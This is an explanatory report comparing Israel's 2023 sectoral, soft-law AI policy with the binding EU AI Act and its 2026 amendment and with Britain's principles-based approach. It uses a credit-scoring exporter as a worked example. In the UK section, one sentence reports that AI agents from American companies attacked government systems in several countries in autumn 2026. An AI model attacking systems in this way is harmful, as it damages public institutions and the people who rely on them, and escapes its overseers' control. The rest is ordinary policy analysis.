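# Israel's 2023 AI policy compared with the EU AI Act and the UK approach

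## What Israel adopted in December 2023

Israel's policy on artificial intelligence is a set of government guidelines on how existing regulators should approach AI in the private sector. The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology wrote it with the economic law department of the Ministry of Justice and published it in December 2023. Because it is guidance rather than a statute, companies cannot violate it. The guidance comes with a list of ethical principles. *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the ministry's official English summary of a longer Hebrew text, states that these principles do not bind regulators or organisations and are not a tool for interpreting the law.

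Israel chose sectoral regulation, in which the existing regulator of each field makes the rules for AI, so that a banking supervisor deals with credit scoring and a health regulator with diagnostic software. Where possible, it preferred soft law, meaning non-binding instruments such as principles, guidance, voluntary standards and self-regulation. The EU's AI Act is instead a binding horizontal law, which covers AI across all sectors of the economy. Both take a risk-based approach, matching the strictness of rules to the risk of a use, but Israel lets each regulator judge the risk, while the AI Act sets out risk classes in the law itself.

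Israel declined to pass an AI law, but its contract, tort, consumer protection and privacy laws already apply to AI, as do its rules for medicine, vehicle safety, banking and insurance. The policy concerns what regulators should do where these laws and rules do not suit AI well.

### From Resolution 212 to the final text

Work on the policy began on 1 August 2021 with a cabinet decision on high-tech, *Government Resolution No. 212*. It approved the first phase of a plan for AI and data science from the Telem Forum, a body that coordinates national research infrastructure. It also put the innovation minister in charge of AI policy, including regulation and ethics, and told her to take account of internationally accepted principles. On 24 February 2023, Resolution 173 adopted a national AI programme and instructed the ministry to set up a "knowledge and coordination center" for the field. According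 to *Israel's New AI Policy*, a primer from the think tank Israel Tech Policy Institute, the first resolution assigned 550 million shekels (about $146 million) to the plan and the second up to 500 million for 2023 to 2026. Expert reports in 2020 had asked for roughly ten times as much or more.

Orit Farkash-Hacohen, then the minister, signed a draft of the policy on 30 October 2022, between the two resolutions, and the ministry opened it to public comment in November. The Hebrew draft, *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* ("regulation and ethics policy in the field of artificial intelligence in Israel", 2022), includes an annex of about a hundred pages that gives the reasoning condensed in the English summary. The law firm AYR, in *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), told its clients that the final text kept the draft's principles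 and made "concrete and important additions". The annex is therefore a fair guide to the thinking behind the policy, though it predates the final text.

Farkash-Hacohen's successor, Ofir Akunis, endorsed the final text on 13 December 2023, according to *Proactive caution* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ministry announced it on 17 December, days after EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act. Akunis also said he meant to ask the cabinet for a decision directing regulators to follow the policy, in a statement carried by the science news site Hayadan in *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*. The cabinet had not taken that decision when the Israel Tech Policy Institute wrote its primer. In December 2023, then, the policy had a minister's authority, which is less than that of a government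 resolution and much less than that of a statute.

### The seven challenges

The ministry organised its analysis around seven problems. It called them "challenges" because it wanted regulators to weigh the benefits of AI together with the risks.

The first issue is discrimination. A system that learns from biased data can repeat the bias at scale, even if it isn't given a person's ethnicity or income, because it can use a stand-in such as a postal code. The ministry's draft gives an example from American healthcare. A system for finding high-risk patients who needed extra care picked too few Black patients because it treated past medical spending as a sign of illness, and less had been spent on Black patients.

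Without human oversight, errors can go unnoticed, but many of these systems are meant to automate decisions. The ministry therefore asks when a human should be involved and how to divide responsibility between person and machine. Explainability is the ability to give an understandable account of how a system works or why it reached a decision. Many models are hard to explain, and a broad duty to do so could be expensive and expose trade secrets. Disclosure is a concern because people may not know that they are dealing with an AI system, sometimes because its operator prefers not to tell them.

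The remaining three are older legal problems in a new setting. AI systems can fail or be manipulated, which matters most when they act in the physical world. Developers usually have their own reasons to prevent this, so the ministry expects regulators to step in only in some cases. Liability law presumes that a person acted, and it is unclear who should be liable for a system whose behaviour nobody could predict. Privacy law limits the reuse of personal data and requires its deletion, but developers want large amounts of old data for training.

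### What regulators should do

Under the first of the policy's six regulatory principles, each sectoral regulator decides whether its field needs AI rules, based on a concrete need and the rules already in force there. The ministry explicitly prefers this to broad horizontal legislation. Regulators should still coordinate to keep to a uniform government policy.

The second principle is international interoperability, which means that countries' rules are consistent enough for a company to sell a product built for one market in another without redesigning it or having it reassessed from scratch. Before writing a rule, a regulator should look at what leading countries and international organisations have done and follow it as far as possible. The 2022 draft states more bluntly that Israel should avoid inventing its own AI rules outside exceptional cases. It links this to a general Israeli law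 of 2021 on good regulation, which already steers regulators towards the standards of international bodies and of developed countries with significant markets.

The third concerns risk. A regulator should assess each specific use, weigh its danger against its benefits and existing safeguards, and regulate accordingly. It should also push companies to manage risk themselves. The draft contrasts a system that recommends films or songs with one that makes medical diagnoses or credit decisions. Two uses within one sector may also deserve different treatment. The drawback of this flexibility is that two regulators can reach different conclusions about similar systems.

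Under the fourth principle, regulators should proceed in small steps and experiment. The main instrument is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes or adapts rules for selected participants for a limited time. According to the draft, rules are easiest to impose while a technology is young, before anyone knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the market has settled and is hard to change. The draft recommends regulations and procedures over primary legislation where there is a choice, since they are quicker to amend. It also describes a "reverse sandbox" for fields with no rules yet, in which the regulator adds temporary conditions to a new technology and learns from the trial before deciding on anything permanent.

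Fifth, regulators should use soft regulation where possible, including ethical principles, standards, voluntary recommendations and self-regulation, with or without supervision. The annex to the draft is more cautious about this than the summary. According to the annex, self-regulation suits cases where regulator and industry trust each other, where the rules are tailored to a particular firm, and above all where the risks are small. The annex warns that industry-made rules may protect rights poorly, that unsupervised rules have no state enforcement behind them, and that large firms may write standards that keep small competitors out. Regulators should be more careful about relying on soft tools when the danger is greater, and the policy allows them to impose binding rules on dangerous uses.

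Finally, the sixth principle asks regulators to consult industry (especially small firms), academia, civil society and the public. Companies know far more about their systems than the officials who oversee them. The draft adds that government needs its own technical expertise so that it can form a view independently of the companies.

### The ethical principles and their OECD model

The policy takes its ethical principles, with some adjustments, from the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. All members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that includes Israel, endorsed the recommendation, as did several other countries. It is not binding, but the OECD intended it to make national policies more compatible. The Israeli ministry valued it as common ground between governments with different legal approaches, particularly the EU and the United States.

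Israel's list has six items where the OECD's has five:

- AI should promote growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation.
- It should be human-centric, respecting the rule of law, fundamental rights and public interests, and especially human dignity and privacy.
- Developers and users should consider the risk of bias and discrimination, and also AI's potential to promote equality.
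- It should be transparent and explainable.
- It should be reliable, robust, secure and safe throughout its life.
- Those who develop, operate or use it should be accountable for its proper functioning and for applying the other principles.

There is an extra item because Israel separates human-centred values from fairness, while the OECD treats them together. Israeli leadership in innovation is a local addition, and the Israel Tech Policy Institute says an item like this is closer to a goal than an ethical principle.

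The transparency principle became more specific between the draft and the final text. In 2022 the ministry asked developers and users only to take into account the need to inform people and explain decisions. Under the 2023 summary, people should be told when they are interacting with an AI system and when one is helping to decide something about them, and they should get an explanation they can understand. All three apply only "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases", and technical limits and intellectual property can justify doing less.

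### The proposed machinery

Regulators acting alone may produce inconsistent rules, so the ministry proposed an AI Policy Coordination Center, which it would run with the Ministry of Justice and staff with civil servants who are experts in policy, regulation, technology and law. The center would advise regulators on whether they need AI rules and help write them, reduce overlaps between agencies, monitor and update the policy, represent Israel in international forums on AI regulation, and publish tools for regulators and companies. It could neither order a regulator to act nor strike down a rule, so its influence would depend on its expertise and the officials backing it.

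Those officials would sit on a steering committee led by a senior figure from the innovation ministry. The committee would also include the ministries of justice and finance, the Regulatory Authority, the Privacy Protection Authority, the National Digital Agency and the Israel Innovation Authority, the state body that funds technology companies. Sectoral regulators, such as the banking supervisor, are not listed as members. They would meet with experts in a separate forum to share information, and a second forum would bring in industry, academia and civil society.

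Two other tasks were more immediate. Each regulator was to map how the companies it oversees use AI and what risks result, so that any rule would be based on facts. The coordination centre was to lead work on a common risk management tool, so that regulators and companies would assess systems in the same terms. The Israel Tech Policy Institute judged that a flexible framework would succeed only if the government funded these efforts. At the time of its assessment, staffing had barely begun and the money had not been allocated.

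### What the policy leaves out

The policy covers only the private sector. The government was separately preparing rules for its own use of AI, and the institute pointed out that public-sector systems may also have far-reaching consequences. The policy left for later work both foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and frontier AI, the most capable systems then available. The timing helps explain this gap, since the minister signed the draft a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

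Israel's decision not to adopt a horizontal law was provisional. The draft limits the decision with the words "at this stage", and the final policy calls for periodic review of whether such a law has become necessary, including for problems shared by several sectors.

### Why the government did not legislate

In its draft, the ministry acknowledged substantial arguments for a single AI law. Many problems of AI are the same in every sector, and separate rules for each can produce gaps, contradictions and uncertainty. But the ministry argued that AI's uses were too varied for a single law to fit well, so regulators would end up writing specific rules anyway. It added that legislation is slow, and that a statute might be out of date by the time it passed and hard to change afterwards. It also thought that Israel needed to learn more before regulating. An earlier report on AI in financial services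 had similarly concluded that uniform principles for all uses would for now do more harm than good.

Trade also shaped the policy. Israel's home market is small, and its companies often build for buyers abroad. According to the draft, unusual Israeli rules could keep foreign systems out of the country, and domestic rules should support exports to the main target markets. Meir Levin, the deputy attorney general for economic law, gave both reasons when the policy came out. A 2023 Israel Innovation Authority report, cited by the IAPP, put high-tech at 18% of GDP, nearly twice its share in the United States. The Israel Tech Policy Institute offers another explanation, that Israeli governments find it hard to pass innovative legislation quickly and had been amending the privacy law piecemeal since 2011.

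The government also argued that it was doing what other countries did. The ministry's draft calls the European Commission's 2021 proposal the most detailed legislative model of its kind in the world and describes its risk classes at length, but does not recommend that Israel copy it. It groups Britain with the United States, Japan and Singapore as leading countries that had taken a different approach. According to the draft, the British government accepted in its July 2022 paper that the European approach is useful for coordinating several countries, but found it too blunt to allow tailoring. It also thought that leaving regulators entirely to themselves would cause confusion. It therefore proposed a set of common principles outside statute, which each regulator would interpret for its own field, and Israel's design is very close to this. The UK government's fuller statement, *A pro-innovation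 approach to AI regulation* (2023), came out in March 2023, too late for the draft but well before the final policy.

The draft names the EU, the United States and Britain among those whose rules Israel should match, but they were already splitting over whether to have a framework law at all. When they disagree, the draft says, Israel should choose among the accepted approaches on their merits and keep the content of its rules compatible with those of global markets, even if the legal form differs. It does not say which market should take precedence when the contents conflict.

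## The EU AI Act, and how it reaches an Israeli company

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, less than eight months after Israel published its policy. Most governments had by then responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU chose binding rules, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. Only part of the Act applies so far. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added two prohibitions.

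### What the Act bans, regulates and leaves alone

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans some practices, including manipulation that causes significant harm, social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or school.

Companies may sell high-risk systems if they first meet a long set of requirements. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, hiring, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. AI that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

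Transparency duties apply where people could be misled. A chatbot's developer must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, developers of generative systems must mark the output as artificial, and anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is one. The Act places almost no requirements on other systems, such as spam filters. Their providers (the companies that develop them) and deployers (those that use them professionally) must still support AI literacy among their staff, but since July 2026 they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

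The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which Israel's policy left for later work. A provider must document its model, inform those who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then also evaluate and secure the model, reduce the systemic risk and report serious incidents.

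| Type of breach | Rules apply from | Maximum fine: fixed sum or share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025; two new bans from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose model duties | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
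| Misleading information to authorities | 2 August 2025 | €7.5 million or 1% |

A large company can be fined up to the higher of the two figures. A small or medium-sized company, with fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, can be fined only up to the lower one, except in cases involving general-purpose models. A small firm with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks a fine of at most €600,000 for breaching a high-risk duty. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, but not for prohibited practices.

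The new bans cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the law by selling a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. A professional user breaks it only by using a system to produce such material.

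### How the Act applies outside the EU

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendment did not change this main rule.

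Suppose a French lender sends loan applications to a company in Tel Aviv, which runs its model on its own servers and returns a score for each. The Act applies because the lender uses the scores in France, even though the software never leaves Israel. This rule stops European companies from avoiding the Act by contracting the work out to another country. Its scope is unclear, because the Act's preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that the output be used there. An Israeli firm might therefore be covered if a client passes its scores to Europe without telling the firm. The Act does not cover an Israeli bank that scores local customers for its own loans in Israel.

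The Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which matters to Israel's defence exporters. It also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

### Selling a credit-scoring model in the EU

An Israeli firm that sells European lenders a model for scoring consumers' creditworthiness is the provider, and each lender is a deployer. Annex III lists scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. It does not cover the scoring of companies. Some Annex III systems can avoid high-risk classification because they do only a narrow or preparatory task, but this exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals, as consumer credit scoring does. The model is therefore high-risk even if the loans are small and a loan officer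 makes the final decision.

The firm must also comply with the ban on social scoring, which forbids rating people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating leads to unjustified treatment, or to harm in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban does not cover a model built on repayment history, but it might cover one that uses data about applicants' social lives.

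**Risk management.** The firm must manage risks for as long as the product is on the market. It has to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and test the model against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. For a credit score, the obvious risks are wrongful refusal and discrimination.

**Data governance.** Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must reflect the place where customers will use the system. This is an obstacle for exporters because a model trained on data about Israeli borrowers may be inaccurate for Polish ones. The firm must also look for bias and correct it. It may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must restrict access to the sensitive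 data, not share them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

**Documentation.** The firm must write a technical file describing the model's design, data, testing and limits, and keep it for ten years. The system must log its operation automatically, and the firm must give lenders instructions that explain the system's accuracy and known risks. The firm also needs written procedures for design, testing and compliance, called a quality management system. The EU's amendment lets small, medium-sized and small mid-cap companies use a simplified form for the technical file. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies can also simplify parts of their quality management. These definitions depend on size, so an Israeli start-up should qualify.

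**Human oversight.** The firm must design the product so that a person at the lender can understand its limits, interpret its scores, guard against trusting it too readily (automation bias), and override or stop the system. The model must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack.

The firm can carry out the conformity assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, the Act provides for outside assessors only in biometrics. The firm checks its quality system and technical file against the requirements, signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. A substantial change to the model requires a new assessment, unless the firm planned for the change, such as regular retraining within set limits, and covered it in the original assessment.

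**EU representative and registration.** Before selling, a provider outside the EU must appoint an EU representative in writing. The representative holds the documents, answers the authorities and must end the mandate if the provider breaks its obligations. The provider then registers itself and the system in a public EU database.

After the sale, the firm must collect data on how the model performs in use and fix problems. It must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the firm could have to report a model that discriminates unlawfully even if nobody was physically harmed.

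Lenders must also assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs, tell applicants about its use, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A refused applicant can ask the lender to explain the system's role in the decision. The EU's general data protection law already restricts fully automated loan decisions and gives applicants a right to human intervention. In a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be a fully automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

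The lender becomes the provider instead if it turns the Israeli firm's general analytics tool into a credit scorer, or if it puts its own name on the finished product. Under the amended text, the Israeli firm must still give the lender documentation, details of known failure modes and technical access for testing, and can be fined if it does not. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

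### Why the EU wanted one law, and why it postponed it

The EU gave two main reasons for a horizontal law. First, separate national rules could have split its internal market, while one law lets a company sell in every member state on the same terms. Second, AI brings its own risks to many fields, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, opacity and new kinds of attack, and older product laws do not fully address them.

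Israel's ministry had objected that AI's uses are too varied for one law. Another objection is that the maker of an AI-equipped machine could face two sets of safety rules. The EU partly accepted this in 2026, when it moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and told the European Commission, its executive, to write equivalent ones into the machinery law by August 2028. For other products in Annex I, the Commission can remove particular duties where the product law protects people equally well. These changes bring the Act somewhat closer to sectoral regulation, but they don't affect credit scoring.

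The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I, but the amendment delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. According to its preamble, technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. A company that follows the standards is presumed to meet the law's requirements. Without them, the Israeli firm could still assess its own model, but would have to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means.

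The case against the delay is that loan applicants must wait longer for the Act's safeguards because public bodies and standards organisations missed their deadlines. Data protection law gives applicants some protection in the meantime, but it doesn't require a developer to test its model for bias before selling it. The transitional rule strengthens the objection, because a company that lawfully sells a high-risk system in the EU before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

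This gives the Israeli firm a reason to launch its credit model before 2 December 2027 and then change it as little as possible. The advantage may not last, because credit models need updating as the economy changes, and the amendment does not specify whether routine retraining is a significant change. A firm preparing now also lacks some of the help it was promised. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring after sale, and member states have until 2 August 2027 to open their regulatory sandboxes.

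### The same firm at home

In Israel the firm needs no AI-specific assessment, representative or registration to sell the same model. Most of the pressure comes through its customers, because financial regulators supervise lenders, not their software suppliers. The Banking Supervision Department of the Bank of Israel supervises banks and credit card companies, and the Capital Market, Insurance and Savings Authority supervises other lenders.

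The fullest account of these rules is the inter-ministerial team's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2025), the final version of an interim report from late 2024. The team came from the justice and finance ministries, the banking, insurance and securities supervisors, and the competition authority. It presented its work as a direct continuation of the 2023 policy of Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology. The report is not itself binding, but it describes several binding rules.

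The most important rule for a bank is Directive 369 on model risk, which the banking supervisor issued in August 2024 and based on American guidance. It covers both AI models and ordinary statistical ones. A bank must develop and validate its models rigorously, put its board and senior management in charge of oversight, and document how the models work. For AI, the directive emphasizes fairness, human involvement, explainable results, and the right of affected people to get information and contest an outcome. A bank can hardly meet these requirements with a model it buys unless the supplier provides much of the evidence, so the Israeli firm supplying the model will have to produce some of the same material as in Europe.

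A separate directive on consumer credit, in force since March 2024, requires banks to set interest rates fairly and in line with each borrower's risk. Israel's credit-data law restricts the information that can be used in a credit rating, and the team warned lenders not to get around it by using stand-ins for forbidden data. Anti-discrimination law applies whether a person or a model makes the decision.

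The firm also has direct duties if it trains its model on personal data. Israeli privacy law requires informed consent or a basis in legislation, and limits the use of data to the purpose for which people provided it. The team proposed new legal grounds for AI development. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *AI Use in the Financial Sector*, a law firm's summary of the report, says this may require legislation. It also says the report effectively drops the need for fresh consent to train on old customer data. The team wrote more cautiously that the need for fresh consent depends on what customers originally agreed to and what the lender now plans to do.

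The team's recommendations on individual decisions were less demanding than EU law. It opposed a general duty to explain every AI decision, and suggested limiting the duty to cases such as important decisions that go against the customer. Even then, a partial explanation or close monitoring of results might be enough. It recommended real-time human involvement only for high-risk decisions that matter greatly to a person, where AI plays a significant part and no other safeguard is adequate. Barnea Jaffa Lande point out that the report, unlike European legislation, does not require lenders to offer a human alternative.

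The lender remains responsible to the customer but can seek compensation from its supplier by contract. The team also suggested that, before a lender uses a system, regulators might one day consider which rules the system's developer must follow. If they did, complying with the EU Act could help an Israeli developer at home.

Much of this is still untested. The team did not expect banks to adopt fully automated AI underwriting soon, partly because their existing statistical models work and they are reluctant to take the risk. The Bank of Israel's *שימוש ב-AI* ("use of AI"), part of its survey of the banking system for 2025, describes only early experiments during 2024 and 2025. The supervisor nevertheless thought it was time to examine how banks govern AI, because it expected them to use it more in the coming years.

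### Two meanings of "risk-based"

For the credit-scoring firm, the main difference is who decides how risky its product is. In the EU, the legislature classified consumer credit scoring as high-risk, and the firm cannot change that by arguing that its own model is harmless. It must still assess the model's risks and decide how to reduce them. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III within limits set by the Act.

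The Israeli team proposed two risk levels, low-to-medium and high, and would let the lender make the initial classification. A financial regulator could later overrule the lender or declare a whole type of system high-risk. The lender would consider the risk to customers, the public and itself. The EU classifies systems by their risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not consider a bank's losses.

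An Israeli lender could put a model that sets mortgage terms in the high level and one that helps staff review small overdrafts in the lower level. Under the EU Act, both are high-risk if they score individuals. Israel's method can spare a modest tool from expensive controls. But a lender that rates its own system has a reason to choose the lower level, and two lenders may rate the same product differently. The supplier would then have to satisfy each customer separately, while in the EU it can prepare one file for all its customers.

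The EU Act and Israel's policy differ less in enforcement. Under the Act, national financial supervisors generally oversee the AI that banks use in their financial services, and Israel relies on the same kind of body.

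## The UK white paper, and how the British and Israeli systems have worked

Britain has left AI to its existing regulators since 2018, when the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that a blanket AI law would be inappropriate (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, 2023). The government kept this approach in its March 2023 white paper, which gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields. Four of them, on safety, openness, fairness and accountability, resemble items on Israel's list. The fifth is that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

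The UK government declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. It argued that using AI to look for scratches on machinery is fairly low-risk, even if the machinery is part of critical infrastructure. It also said regulators should consider what is lost by not using AI, for example in healthcare.

Regulators were to start with their existing powers, because the government feared that early legislation would burden companies and soon become outdated. Some regulators replied that they had no statutory basis for considering the principles. The government therefore expected to add a legal duty to have "due regard" to them, when Parliament had time. The duty would require regulators to show that they had considered the principles, but they could still conclude that their field needed no action. If the system worked well without the duty, the government would not introduce it.

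Companies had complained of conflicting demands from different regulators, and small firms have the least capacity to deal with them. In response, the government planned central support functions. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators, write guidance on the principles, support sandboxes and compare British rules with foreign ones. The government ruled out a new AI regulator, which it thought would cause confusion and conflict with the existing expert bodies.

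Britain also has a constitutional reason for regulating AI by sector. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control some fields where AI matters, such as health and education, while the UK Parliament controls data protection. According to Roberts and colleagues, Parliament would have to base a law like the EU's on its own powers or get the devolved governments' consent, unless it broke a convention and imposed the law. Israel has no devolved parliaments, so it could more easily pass a law covering all sectors.

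### How the two policies compare

| | Israel, December 2023 | UK, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Six, adapted from the OECD's | Five, building on the OECD's |
| Legal force | None; periodic review of whether a horizontal law is needed | None at first; possibly a duty on regulators later |
| Central body | An advisory coordination centre run by two ministries | Support functions inside government, possibly independent later |
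| Frontier models | Left for later | Discussed, without specific duties |
| Public sector | Excluded | Included |

The British and Israeli lists of principles differ less than they seem to. Israel's list includes economic growth and human-centred values, which the British government treated as aims of the whole policy. Only the British list has a separate principle on contesting decisions, but the white paper created no new rights or routes to redress.

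The difference in legal force matters more. Britain had a specific next step in mind if voluntary application failed, while Israel had only a general commitment to review its approach. Because Britain included the public sector, much of its early guidance concerned public bodies. One example is the College of Policing's national guidance on when police in England and Wales may use live facial recognition.

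An Israeli firm selling its credit-scoring model to British lenders would face a system closer to Israel's than to the EU's, with no AI-specific conformity assessment or registration. The white paper's examples of unfair AI include a credit-scoring tool trained on biased data that leads a lender to offer different terms by race or gender. The Equality Act 2010 already covers such discrimination, data protection law covers fair processing and fully automated decisions, and the Financial Conduct Authority has its own rules for lenders. The firm would therefore have to satisfy each lender that it can use the model and comply with these rules. The government left open how developers and users should divide responsibility for the principles, which could cause confusion. The white paper gives the hypothetical example of an insurer that delays an AI product because it cannot tell what the rules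 require.

### Britain's missing AI bill

The UK government did not introduce the duty on regulators when it responded to the white paper consultation in February 2024. It gave regulators £10 million to build their AI expertise and asked several of them to publish their plans by the end of April. It also examined the case for new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, which don't fall clearly within any one regulator's remit.

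The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most advanced AI models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. Israel's policy contained no plan for a comparable body.

After Labour won the 2024 election, its government promised in July to introduce laws governing the developers of the most powerful models, but no bill followed. In a debate published by Westminster Brief in January 2026, a member of the House of Lords complained that companies had to prepare for rules that might be strict without knowing what they would be. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill either.

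It did contain the Regulating for Growth Bill, which has powers for sandboxes. The government had already proposed an "AI Growth Lab" in which companies could test products under modified rules. A minister told MPs in December 2025 that regulators would monitor these trials very closely (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and quickly abolished the technology department, which had published the white paper. He spread responsibility for technology policy across several departments, as Ball describes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026). In September ministers admitted that parts of the abolished department had still not been reassigned, Koopman reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). The white paper had placed the central functions inside government so that they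 could start quickly and adapt, but this also means that a prime minister can rearrange them in a week.

Pressure for binding rules grew in the autumn, after AI agents from American companies attacked government systems in several countries. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson conceded the existing framework might not always be sufficient. But Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but that does not make developing a model illegal.

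The government has instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Secondary legislation and a consultation would supply the details, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In the comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If so, it could also apply to Israeli developers.

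In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules for frontier AI. One was the lack of a statutory power to obtain access to models, which leaves the AI Security Institute dependent on developers' cooperation. The committee also found gaps in mandatory incident reporting, safety evidence before release, liability, and powers to stop dangerous activity.

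Parliament's human rights committee had also called, in September, for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to risk, which would have moved Britain towards the EU's model. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, as reported in Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has no timetable for an AI bill. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

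### Was the early British criticism right?

Roberts and colleagues reviewed the white paper two months after it came out, and much of their assessment has held up. They thought regulators who know their fields could write rules that fit better than a general law would, and update them without a new statute. They also noted that guidance protects people only as well as the underlying law does, and that regulators moved at different speeds. The data protection authority had been active from the start, while the equality regulator published nothing on AI between 2018 and 2021.

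Their best prediction was that the approach would be weakest on general-purpose systems, which affect many sectors at once. Most of the Commons committee's ten gaps concern these systems, and after two years of promises there is still no law for them. They also noted that the white paper gave little detail about the resources or structure of the central functions, and the confusion of 2026 supports their point.

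Their fear that ministers would promote innovation by weakening checks is harder to judge. The sandbox proposals would relax some rules, but the government has also spent more on testing and is seeking new security powers. One of their comparisons with the EU is now out of date. They wrote that legislators could revise the AI Act to deal with large language models only while it was a draft, but the EU amended it less than two years after it entered into force, although mostly to postpone duties.

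### Israel after the policy

In December 2023, Israel's innovation minister said he would ask the cabinet to direct regulators to follow the policy. The State Comptroller, who audits the government, checked the policy's status in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a November report on an audit that ran from June 2023 to March 2024. The government had not approved the policy's principles by the end of the audit. That was only three months after the policy was published, so the finding shows that the policy began without the cabinet's backing but shows little about what happened later.

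The comptroller's wider and more serious criticism was that no body had overall responsibility for drawing up a national AI programme, pooling its budget and supervising its progress. The innovation ministry was supposed to lead the government's work on AI, and under Farkash-Hacohen it had prepared a national programme. After the government changed, the programme stalled and the ministry confined itself to particular issues, though it did finish its regulatory policy during this period.

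Money was also slow to arrive. By the end of 2023, the responsible bodies had committed about 220 million of the 550 million shekels that the cabinet had approved for 2021 to 2023. They had used 11% of the money for high-performance computing. They signed the agreement for the second phase only in September 2024, more than a year and a half after the cabinet approved it. These budgets were mainly for computing, research and language technology, so they are indirect evidence about regulation. Still, the delays make it less surprising that the coordination centre had barely any staff and no allocated money when the Israel Tech Policy Institute looked at it.

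The comptroller wrote that Israel lagged behind the EU because the EU had passed a law on AI. This criticism should carry less weight than the rest of the audit, because Israel had decided against such a law, at least for the time being. The lack of a law was therefore not a failure to carry out the policy, whether or not the decision was wise.

Individual Israeli regulators acted without waiting for central direction. Financial regulators produced the model risk directive and the inter-ministerial team's report, and the Privacy Protection Authority published draft guidance in 2025 on how privacy law applies to AI. All of them relied on existing laws and powers.

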